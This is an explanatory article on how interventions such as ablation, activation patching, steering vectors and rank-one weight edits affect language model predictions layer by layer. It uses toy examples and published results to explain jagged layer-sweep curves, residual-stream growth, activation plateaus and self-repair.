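# Uneven effects across layers and small logit changes in experiments on language model internals

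## What is measured when one layer of a language model is changed?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Interpretability researchers try to find out how the network arrives at those probabilities. One of their standard methods is the intervention, in which they deliberately change the model's internal state or its weights at one point, leave everything else alone, and record how the prediction changes. Since a model has dozens of layers, researchers often repeat the same intervention at each layer in turn, which is called a layer sweep, and plot the effect against depth.

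Curves showing the effect at each layer are often jagged, with peaks in unexpected places or changes of sign. Many of the effects are a small fraction of a logit, the unit in which a model scores candidate words. The meaning of such a curve depends first on what a layer contributes and exactly what the researcher changed there.

### The transformer as a running sum

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which first splits text into tokens. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model looks up a vector for each token (hundreds of numbers in a small model, up to tens of thousands in a large one) and passes the vectors through its layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block lets each token position take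 in information from earlier positions but not later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each position separately.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output from it and adds that output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the growing vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel that does no processing of its own: layers read from it and write to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes the negative. If x(0) is the token's starting vector, or embedding, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer l, then after L layers the stream at one position holds

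x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at "in". That stream starts as the embedding of "in", which contains no information about the Colosseum. At least one attention block has to bring that information from earlier positions before the stream at "in" can favour "Rome".

After the last layer the model turns this vector into scores. It divides the vector by its own overall size, rescales each entry by a learned factor, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one logit per token. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

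p(Rome) = exp(logit of Rome) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The logit difference, which is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", therefore equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The logit of "Rome" also splits into one contribution from the embedding and one from each block, provided the researcher keeps the divisor in the normalisation step fixed, because everything else between the sum and the logits is linear.

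Some new models do not use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers with a constrained matrix. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each layer reads a weighted sum of earlier outputs, and the model computes new weights for every token. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. Researchers developed the methods described next for models that use the plain sum.

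### Four interventions on one prompt

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know how layer 15, a middle layer, affects that prediction.

Ablation removes what a layer adds to the stream. The model runs as usual up to layer 15, where the researcher replaces the output of the attention block, the MLP block or both, then lets the remaining layers run. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, so the stream passes through unchanged. Mean ablation uses the layer's average output over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning inside the model. Resample ablation uses the layer's output on another prompt, which keeps the replacement realistic but brings in information from that prompt. McGrath, Rahtz and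 colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially from one to the next.

In every version, the result measures how much the answer depends on the layer's output, for whatever reason. The model's internal state reflects that the text is English, that the sentence gives a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation that damages any of this information can lower the score of "Rome", as Heimersheim and Nanda explain.

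Activation patching isolates the effect of a specific difference between two prompts. The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the state at layer 15 and one token position with the saved one, lets the later layers run, and compares the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift towards "Paris" comes from that difference. Copying only a block's output is the same as resample ablation with a carefully matched source prompt. Copying the entire residual stream at a position includes everything that the layers up to 15 have added there, so a large effect shows that information about the landmark was present by layer 15, but not that layer 15 added it.

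Patching can also be done in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying a state from a prompt that produces the behaviour into a run on a prompt that does not, and "noising" for the reverse. Denoising tests whether the state is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the state is necessary for it. A component can have no effect in one direction and a full effect in the other. For example, if a later component responds only when it receives signals from both of two earlier components, A and B, then restoring A alone does nothing, while breaking A alone ruins the answer. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone brings the answer back and breaking A alone does nothing.

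Steering adds a vector to the stream without removing what is already there. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtains the vector from two prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, by subtracting their states at one layer. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the difference over many pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer letter, then added the result, times a multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt. In the Colosseum example, a researcher might average the layer-15 state over sentences about Paris, subtract the average over sentences about Rome, and add the difference at "in". If this raises the logit for "Paris", the later layers respond to that direction, but the result doesn't show whether the model was using it when it answered "Rome".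 The researcher also chooses the vector's length, which can be substantial. One style vector in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) moved the state by roughly a third of the state's norm.

A weight edit changes the model's parameters, so it persists across prompts. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They treat the second matrix W of an MLP block as a lookup table that turns a key, the pattern inside the block when the model has just read the subject, into a value, the vector that the block writes to the stream. To move the Colosseum to Paris, a researcher records the key k at the last token of "Colosseum", averaged over 50 short random prefixes, and searches by optimisation for a value v that makes the model answer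 "Paris". The researcher then replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C is a covariance matrix of the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying out gives W′k = v exactly, and among all the matrices that satisfy this, W′ disturbs the other stored associations least. A successful edit shows that the layer can supply the new answer, but it doesn't show where the model got the old one.

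These interventions can give different results at the same layer without any of them being wrong. Suppose layers 16 to 18 copy information about the landmark to the token "in", and layer 20 adds nothing useful there. Ablating layer 20 then leaves the prediction of "Rome" unchanged. Patching in the whole state after layer 20 from the Louvre run changes the answer to "Paris", and adding a Paris vector there may well do the same. Editing layer 20's MLP to change its output at the "Colosseum" tokens probably has little effect on the answer, because earlier layers have already copied the information to "in".

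### Total, direct and indirect effect

A change at one layer reaches the output by more than one route. It sits in the running sum and goes straight to the unembedding, and it also alters what later layers read, and therefore what they add. Let y be the logit of "Rome", z the layer's ordinary output and z′ its replacement. Let m stand for the ordinary outputs of all later blocks, and m′ for the outputs they give once z′ is in the stream. The definitions that McGrath and colleagues use then come to this:

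- total effect = y(z′, m′) − y(z, m)
- direct effect = y(z′, m) − y(z, m)
- indirect effect = y(z, m′) − y(z, m)

An ordinary ablation or patch gives the total effect. To get the direct effect, the researcher can hold all later blocks at their outputs from the ordinary run. Another way, which takes less computation, is to multiply the change in the layer's output by the unembedding matrix, again with the normalisation divisor fixed.

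Two invented networks show how far the quantities can part. In both, the stream is a single number, there are two layers and no normalisation, and the final value is the logit of "Rome". The embedding contributes 1, layer 1 adds 2 and layer 2 adds 3, for a logit of 6. The networks differ only in the rule that layer 2 follows. In network A it adds one and a half times the amount by which the stream exceeds 1. In network B it adds 4.5 minus half the stream. Now zero-ablate layer 1:

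| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Layer 1 ablated, layer 2 free to respond | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 |
| Layer 1 ablated, layer 2 held at 3 | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 |
| Layer 1 intact, layer 2 as after the ablation | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| Total effect | −5 | −1 |
| Direct effect | −2 | −2 |
| Indirect effect | −3 | +1 |

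Networks A and B are indistinguishable on the ordinary run, and layer 1 has the same direct effect in both. Its total effect is five times as large in A as in B, because layer 2 in B makes up for part of the loss, a response that researchers call self-repair. A layer can also have a large total effect and no direct effect. For example, a layer's output at the tokens of "Colosseum" can affect the prediction at "in" only through a later attention block, so its effect on that prediction is entirely indirect.

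In the toy networks, the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect because the output is a plain sum. In a real model, normalisation makes the sum inexact, as does the softmax if the researcher measures probabilities. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) shows that the sum holds only approximately for the most influential attention heads of GPT-2 small. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) makes clear that part of the discrepancy comes from how the indirect effect is defined. If researchers measure it with the layer already at its changed value, as y(z′, m′) − y(z′, m), the direct and indirect effects add up to the total by construction.

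Meng and colleagues use "total effect" and "indirect effect" differently. Their total effect is the drop in the right answer's probability when they corrupt the subject of the prompt with noise. Their indirect effect of a state is the rise in that probability when they then restore only that state. In the terms above, this indirect effect is the total effect of a patch, because every later layer can respond to the restored state.

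### What a layer sweep plots, and the shape people expect

A sweep varies only the layer and keeps the intervention, token position and output measure the same. In a plot of the results, the horizontal axis shows the layer's depth and the vertical axis shows the effect, usually averaged over many prompts, as a change in logits, probability or task accuracy.

When an experiment patches the whole stream, the architecture fixes both ends of the curve. At the position of "in", the embedding is identical in the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, so copying it changes nothing, while copying the state after the last layer has the full effect because it replaces everything the unembedding reads. At the landmark's own tokens, the effect is full at the start and zero at the end. Copying the embeddings there is equivalent to typing in the other landmark, and copying the states after the last layer does nothing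 because no attention block remains to carry them to later positions. Since the ends are fixed and each layer adds one term to a sum, it is natural to guess that the effect rises steadily at "in" and falls steadily at the landmark. This guess also fits the common description of a transformer as building its prediction gradually, which Lincroft and colleagues repeat. A sweep of single-layer ablations has no fixed ends. Each point removes a different layer's contribution, and the arithmetic does not tie its effect to those of neighbouring layers.

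People expect effects to rise to a peak and then fall across layers largely because published curves do. Meng and colleagues took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, completed correctly. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token raised that probability most around layer 15, by 8.7 percentage points on average, and less in earlier and later layers. Restoring a single MLP or attention block did almost nothing, so for their equally famous curves for those blocks they restored ten adjacent layers at each point, which made the curves smoother than the single-layer effects. By 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers seldom used this kind of noise any more, partly because it sometimes fails to corrupt the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues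 also found clear peaks when they steered two Llama 2 chat models at every layer for seven behaviours. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

A plausible explanation for why the effect peaks in the middle layers is that later layers reshape an early change before it reaches the output, while a late change leaves too few layers to act on it. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* gives this explanation for the narrow band of layers it found useful. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) finds that the best layers in 14 models are near the point where the model has computed the concept but has not yet selected particular words. Both explanations were proposed after the layer sweeps had been run.

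*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), which tested steering towards calm on a set of cybersecurity challenges, preregistered a prediction of a single peak near layer 21. The measured gains at layers 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 were instead 0.6, 2.3, 0.5, 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points, a broad band with a dip in the middle. The intervals around these means include zero, so the dip may be noise. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) intervened on each of a model's 36 layers separately. Accuracy rose by up to 1.17 points for 21 of the layers, and improved little or fell for the other 15.

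## Why does the effect of an intervention not rise or fall steadily with depth?

Patching the whole residual stream gives a curve with fixed ends, but nothing in the architecture forces a steady path between them.

Suppose the researcher copies the state at "in" from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run after layer 18. The remaining layers then process a Paris-leaning state at "in" and Colosseum states at every earlier position. If attention in layer 20 retrieves information about the landmark again, it adds some support for "Rome", and the effect falls below 100%. The effect can also exceed 100%, for example if layer 22 slightly lowers the score of whichever city matches the landmark. On the ordinary Louvre prompt, layer 22 lowers "Paris". In the patched run, the landmark is the Colosseum, so layer 22 lowers "Rome" instead, and "Paris" ends up further ahead than in the Louvre run. The sweep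 would then show an effect above 100% when the state is copied just before layer 22 and exactly 100% when it is copied after the last layer.

Steering, like single-layer ablation, has no predetermined effect at the first or last layer. If a researcher adds a vector after the last layer, its effect on the logits depends on the unembedding, and may be large, zero, or the opposite of what the researcher wanted.

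### Size, direction and the layers that remain

For small changes, calculus gives a useful approximation. Let h be the stream after layer l, with all token positions stacked into one long vector. Let δ be the change that the intervention makes to it, and y the output measure, say the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then

Δy ≈ J(l) · δ

J(l) is the downstream Jacobian, the list of derivatives of y with respect to every entry of h when all later layers are free to respond. Each layer adds its output to its input, so its own derivative is I + F, where the identity matrix I stands for the stream passing through and F for the layer's response. By the chain rule,

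J(l) = u · (I + F(L)) · … · (I + F(l+2)) · (I + F(l+1))

Here u is the derivative of y with respect to the final stream. Multiplying out the brackets gives the direct effect, u · δ, plus a term for every route through later layers.

The effect depends on the size and direction of δ and on the remaining computation, since each later layer contributes a bracket. The size of δ matters relative to the size of h, because each block normalises the stream before using it, so doubling both h and δ leaves the block's input unchanged.

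This formula also gives the simplest explanation for jagged curves. If a researcher adds the same vector after layer l and then after layer l+1, the two effects differ by J(l+1) · F(l+1) · δ, the part that passes through layer l+1's response. In that case, a jump between neighbouring points indicates a layer that reacts strongly to the vector. But most sweeps also change the vector. Ablation removes layer 14's output at one point of the curve and layer 15's at the next, and researchers usually compute a new steering vector for each layer. Two different vectors can easily have effects of different sizes or opposite signs, even in adjacent layers.

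The effect of an intervention can peak at a layer where nothing special happens. Suppose a hypothetical model with 32 layers encodes a concept at a constant rate, and the effect of amplifying the concept is proportional both to how much of it the model has encoded and to the share of layers remaining. The effect would then peak at layer 16, halfway through the model.

| Layer | Share encoded | Share of layers remaining | Product |
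|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 28 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

The product peaks at layer 16, although layer 16 does exactly what the neighbouring layers do. If the model finished encoding the concept by layer 8, the product would peak there instead.

The size of an added vector relative to the residual stream can by itself make the effect rise or fall steadily with depth. A vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of norm 20 turns the stream by about 27 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 10/20). The same vector turns a stream of norm 200 by about 3 degrees. A later block that normalises its input therefore receives a very different state in the first case and almost the usual one in the second.

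### A fixed vector matters less in a larger stream

Streams do grow with depth in real models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the stream of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The stream's norm rose rapidly, while the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, a layer's output stayed about the same size through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention.

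Training is part of the explanation. Before training, all blocks produce outputs of the same expected norm because they normalise their inputs, so each new output is small relative to the sum already accumulated in the residual stream. A model could learn larger weights in its later layers to compensate, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages this. Ablating a layer in the second half of the model therefore removes a smaller share of the residual stream, which tends to reduce the effect regardless of what the layer computes.

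The direction of the layers' outputs relative to the stream changed at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's output with the stream it joined, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was mostly positive in the early layers, largely negative for the rest of the first half, and positive again from around the middle. The negative values mean that layers were partly erasing what the stream held. Removing such a layer leaves the erased material in place, which could raise or lower the right answer's score. The measure is crude because it gives each layer a single number, so if a layer erases one feature and writes another, the new feature doesn't show up.

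The growth of the stream matters most for steering with vectors of fixed length. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering a model to answer in a chosen language, has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most successful vectors were differences between average states on text in two languages, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength. The score combined the share of answers in the right language with a judge model's rating of their relevance. In early layers, a strength of 1 was enough to score above 80%. Later layers needed more, and a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. High strengths badly damaged the coherence of the answers when applied in early layers but not in late ones.

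The best layer would have appeared near the start of the model in a sweep at strength 1, but near layer 20 in a sweep at strength 5. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that later layers encode language in a more modular way, so an edit there disturbs less. A residual stream whose norm grows with depth would produce much the same pattern even if modularity did not differ, because adding a vector of length 5 changes the direction of a small early stream much more than that of a large later one. Scaling the vector to a constant fraction of the stream's norm at each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

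### Early, middle and late layers do different work

Experiments that remove whole layers suggest that layers do different kinds of work. If they all did the same kind, the only change with depth would be that fewer brackets remained in the Jacobian. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by later standards. On a million tokens of varied text, the altered models generally kept 72 to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy.

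Deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged the models, leaving their predictions close to uniform. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia models, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, and swapping middle layers did even less. Some of this robustness may come from later layers compensating for the missing one.

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages to explain this pattern. The earliest layers combine tokens into words and names. The next layers build up features of the context but do little to predict a particular next token. From about halfway through the model, groups of neurons raise the scores of plausible tokens, and the last layers mostly suppress tokens and features that are no longer useful for the prediction. Lad and colleagues presented the stages as a hypothesis with fuzzy boundaries, and they averaged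 over many tokens, so particular kinds of token may follow a different pattern. If the hypothesis is roughly right, curves of effect against depth should have opposite shapes for different interventions on the same model. Ablation does the most damage at the two ends, while patching and steering work best in the middle, where the model has built features that it has not yet used.

Csordás and colleagues found a simpler division into two halves in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but affected the model's predictions about as much. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts instead of the average, so the low values are fairly convincing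 evidence that layers in the second half have little effect on later ones, at least for the ten maths problems they used.

They then skipped the layer only at positions up to a chosen token and looked at the predictions after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers seem to refine the prediction for the current token and leave little that later tokens use. Their measured importance therefore depends on the experiment, and is high when a researcher measures the next token but mostly low when the researcher changes an earlier token and measures the answer several words later. The important layers were at about the same depth for easy and difficult maths problems, and for questions with few or many reasoning steps.

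The direction of a change can also affect when it alters the output. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. He set aside the unembedding direction of the token the model was about to predict and ranked the remaining directions by how much the state varied along them across prompts. Disrupting the top handful of directions changed the output immediately and often changed what the text was doing. Disrupting the next group changed the output only several tokens later and kept the text's framing. The work is a single-author preprint, and high variance across prompts isn't the same as closeness to the prediction. But if the result holds, an experiment that scores only the next token could miss a real effect of the second group almost entirely.

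### Reading a concept and steering it work best at different layers

Researchers often choose a steering layer with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept from the state at one layer. The layer where the probe is most accurate seems a natural place to add the concept. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this with emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They steered at one layer at a time and measured how much more probable a separate classifier considered the target emotion in the generated text. Counting layers from 0, they found these peaks:

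| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Wang and colleagues scaled each steering vector to a fixed fraction of the state's norm, 12% in the main experiments, so the growth of the residual stream cannot have produced the peaks they found at certain layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the full sweep took 16,800 generated texts. Steering did almost nothing in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. Joy peaked at layer 18 with a gain of 0.19 in probability, anger at layer 17 with 0.08, and sadness at layer 20 with 0.04. Sadness also had a second peak at layer 5 at the lower strength, which shows that small peaks can be unstable.

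The architecture explains much of the failure at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last layer, so no later layer can respond to a vector added to its output, and only the vector's direct effect on the logits is left. A probe at that layer, however, still benefits from everything the model has computed.

The headline figure is less solid. Wang and colleagues describe steering in the middle layers as about 26 times as strong as steering at the best probing layer, but they compare four layers steered together with one layer steered alone. When they steered single layers in the same experiment, the gain was 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.02 at layer 27, a ratio of about 7, and the 95% interval at layer 18 just includes zero. Probing accuracy was also of some use as a guide to where steering works. Across layers, its correlation with the steering effect was between 0.36 and 0.55 in the three models, whereas Wang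 and colleagues had decided beforehand that a correlation below 0.30 would be one sign of a separation between the two. All three models did meet their other criterion, a gap of at least five layers between the peaks.

To explain the peak, they multiplied two factors much like those in the invented example above:

steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The formula has two thresholds, θ and τ, which were chosen separately for each model. It predicted a peak at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which was correct, and at layer 16 in Phi-4, which was one layer off. In MiniCPM it predicted layer 10, but the measured peak was at layer 19. Two adjustable numbers per model make it easy to match one peak, so the successes are weak support for the formula. The failure in MiniCPM is also hard to interpret, because steering four of its layers together had no clear effect,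 so the location of its peak may mean little.

*CLaS-Bench* also shows the gap. Its probes identified the language of a text with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but gentle steering already worked in much earlier layers.

### What happens to a vector after its injection

A vector injected early has more layers in which to influence the output, but also more in which to fade. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector at the tokens of one sentence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and compared the residual stream at each later layer with that of an ordinary run. The cosine similarity between the two runs climbed back towards 1, and the part of the difference that pointed along the injected vector shrank exponentially. They concluded that the network actively removes such perturbations.

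The rise in cosine similarity is poor evidence that later layers are actively removing the vector. In the earlier example with a vector of length 10, the similarity between the original and the altered stream is 0.89 when the norm is 20 and 0.999 when the norm is 200, even if no layer changes the vector. The shrinking component along the vector is better evidence, because later layers have to write in the opposite direction to reduce it. But this component measures only what remains in the original direction, and the model may already have passed the change on in another form.

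Other measurements by Hahami and colleagues suggest that the consequences of an injection grow while the injected vector itself fades. After an injection at layer 2 into one of five sentences, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the altered sentence. The heads in layers 20 to 31 did so in 37% of cases, against 20% by chance. Hahami and colleagues also read the sentence number from the stream at the answer position with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer as if no layers followed. The number was right in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

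This helps explain why injection depth affected the final answer so much. With ten sentences, the model picked the altered one in up to 88% of trials when the injection was at layer 2, but did no better than chance when the injection was at layer 11 or later. A late injection leaves too few layers to detect the change, carry it to the answer position and turn it into a number.

One of their curves changes sign as the injection moves to deeper layers. They asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought and measured how much the injection shifted the logit of "YES" minus that of "NO", relative to a run without an injection. Averaged over five injection strengths, the shift was +1.65 at layer 0, +0.49 at layer 4, −0.13 at layer 8 and −0.33 at layer 12, then stayed between −0.38 and −0.42 from layer 16 to layer 30. The shifts were the same for unrelated factual questions, so they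 were not specific to detection.

A constant offset between the runs with and without an injection would explain the flat stretch more simply than a vector that pushes towards "YES" from early layers and towards "NO" from later ones. An injection at layer 30 has only one layer left to carry it to the answer position, yet it has the same effect as an injection at layer 16. Subtracting −0.41 from every point leaves 2.06, 0.90, 0.28 and 0.08 for layers 0, 4, 8 and 12, and almost nothing afterwards. The effect would then simply decay with depth, and the change of sign would be an artefact. Injecting a vector of zero length through the same code would show whether the offset exists.

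### Plateaus and disproportionate responses to strength

The first-order formula is often inaccurate for language models because it predicts that doubling a vector doubles its effect. A small perturbation of an ordinary internal state can have hardly any effect many layers later, but the effect climbs quickly once the perturbation passes a certain size. Researchers call the range of sizes with little effect an activation plateau.

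Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, mapped plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the state without changing its norm, so that only direction varied. To turn a state a by an angle α towards a direction d, they used

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. They usually rotated the state at layer 2 and measured how far the stream had moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. They chose widely separated layers because earlier work had found plateaus to be more pronounced when more layers lie in between. An early layer is therefore more likely to show a flat response to weak interventions, and a layer near the end should respond more nearly in proportion.

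The plateau ends at different points for different directions. In Gemma-2-9B, directions for wealth and gender, taken from pairs of contrasting sentences, changed the later state more than random directions did at every angle. Across all the directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, sensitivity, measured by the change in the model's predictions, differed by a factor of up to about 70. If a layer sweep uses a new vector at each layer, the effect can therefore jump between layers because one vector lies closer than the next to a direction the model is sensitive to.

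Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether models respond more to meaningful directions than to blends of them, using an exponent p to describe the response. If p is 2, an even blend of two equally sensitive directions leaves the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. If p is larger, the blend needs a larger angle, with a sine 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. The average p was 2.42 for directions from contrasting sentences and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control direction. The difference is consistent but small, since a p of 2.42 gives a factor of about 1.06. They interpret it as a sign that models correct errors while preserving meaningful features, but acknowledge that plateaus could also reflect a general robustness unrelated to error correction, or a tendency to pull unusual states back towards ordinary ones.

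Whatever the cause, a plateau can reverse the order of layers in a sweep. In another invented example, intervening on an early layer has no effect until the intervention turns the layer's state by 10 degrees, after which each further degree adds 0.1 logits. At a late layer, each degree adds 0.02 logits from the start.

| Rotation | Effect at the early layer | Effect at the late layer |
|---|---|---|
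| 5° | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10° | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20° | 1.0 | 0.4 |

At 10 degrees, only the late layer appears to matter. Increasing the angle to 20 degrees doubles the late layer's effect, as the first-order formula predicts, but raises the early layer's effect from nothing to one logit, more than twice that of the late layer.

A researcher can check for this by repeating the sweep at several strengths, including negative ones, and dividing each effect by its strength. Where the first-order formula holds, the curves coincide, and reversing the vector reverses the effect. If the curves differ, the results of a sweep apply only to the strength used. Recording the angle at each layer also helps, because a vector of fixed length can push the stream well past its plateau at an early layer, where the stream is small, but barely change its direction at a late layer, where it is large.

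### Whether layer patterns transfer between models

Since the curve depends on how the stream grows, where a model builds its features and how sensitive it is to particular directions, we have little reason to expect the same shape in every model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method takes the state at some layer while the model reads five worked examples of a task, and the other adds up the average outputs of attention heads that matter for the task. They inserted each result into the model as it read a prompt without examples, and tried every layer on 11 tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. Accuracy varied greatly by layer and by model, and several families showed no improvement even after extensive tuning.

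Da Silva and colleagues also examined DoLa, a method that compares a model's final prediction with a logit-lens prediction from an earlier layer. It relies on the idea that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers. On a test of truthful answers, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the first Llama model, which belongs to the family on which DoLa's inventors had reported results. Among the nine other models, accuracy rose in one, did not change in five and fell in three. In several of them, the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low through most of the layers, then began to rise at the same layer, so the earlier layers offered little useful contrast.

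Within a model family, relative depth is a better guide than layer number to which layers correspond. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a shallower Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one, and the best matches were between layers at the same fraction of the total depth. If a good steering layer is halfway through a small model, the halfway point is a sensible first guess for a larger model in the same family.

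The evidence that steering peaks fall at a similar relative depth is weaker across model families. Wang and colleagues call the location of their peaks an architectural invariant because all three lie between 48% and 74% of the way through the model. Three models are a small sample for such a claim, and older results do not fit it. Panickssery and colleagues found peaks in two Llama 2 models at layer 13 of 32 and around layer 14 or 15 of 40, roughly 35 to 42% of the way through. They tested other behaviours and scaled the vectors differently, so the models may not be the only reason for the difference. A published best layer therefore cannot replace a sweep across the layers of a model from a new family.

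## Why can removing a layer that matters change the prediction so little?

In network B of the first section, layer 2 made up for half of the loss from ablating layer 1. Many language models respond to ablation in a similar way, so a sweep of single-layer ablations can show almost no effect at a layer that contributes a lot to the answer.

Despite its name, self-repair does not require anything in the model to detect damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

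self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the total change in the right token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later attention heads can contribute to this by supplying the missing information, later MLP blocks by subtracting less than usual from the logit, and the final normalisation by scaling up what remains.

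### Other attention heads take over

McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention and MLP block in turn in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a block takes away its output and may also disrupt later blocks that use that output. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures were only weakly related.

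To find the source of the compensation, McGrath and colleagues compared every later block's direct effect before and after an ablation. In one example, after they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. The contributions of the other attention blocks hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

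In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, later blocks restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit predicting the later compensation from the ablated block's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the logit was restored. Attention blocks provided much of the compensation after early layers were ablated, while MLP blocks provided nearly all of it after ablations at layer 23.

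An attention block consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can each copy different information between tokens. Some are backup heads, which contribute more when other heads are removed. The best-documented ones are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary", and three heads called name movers help copy that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

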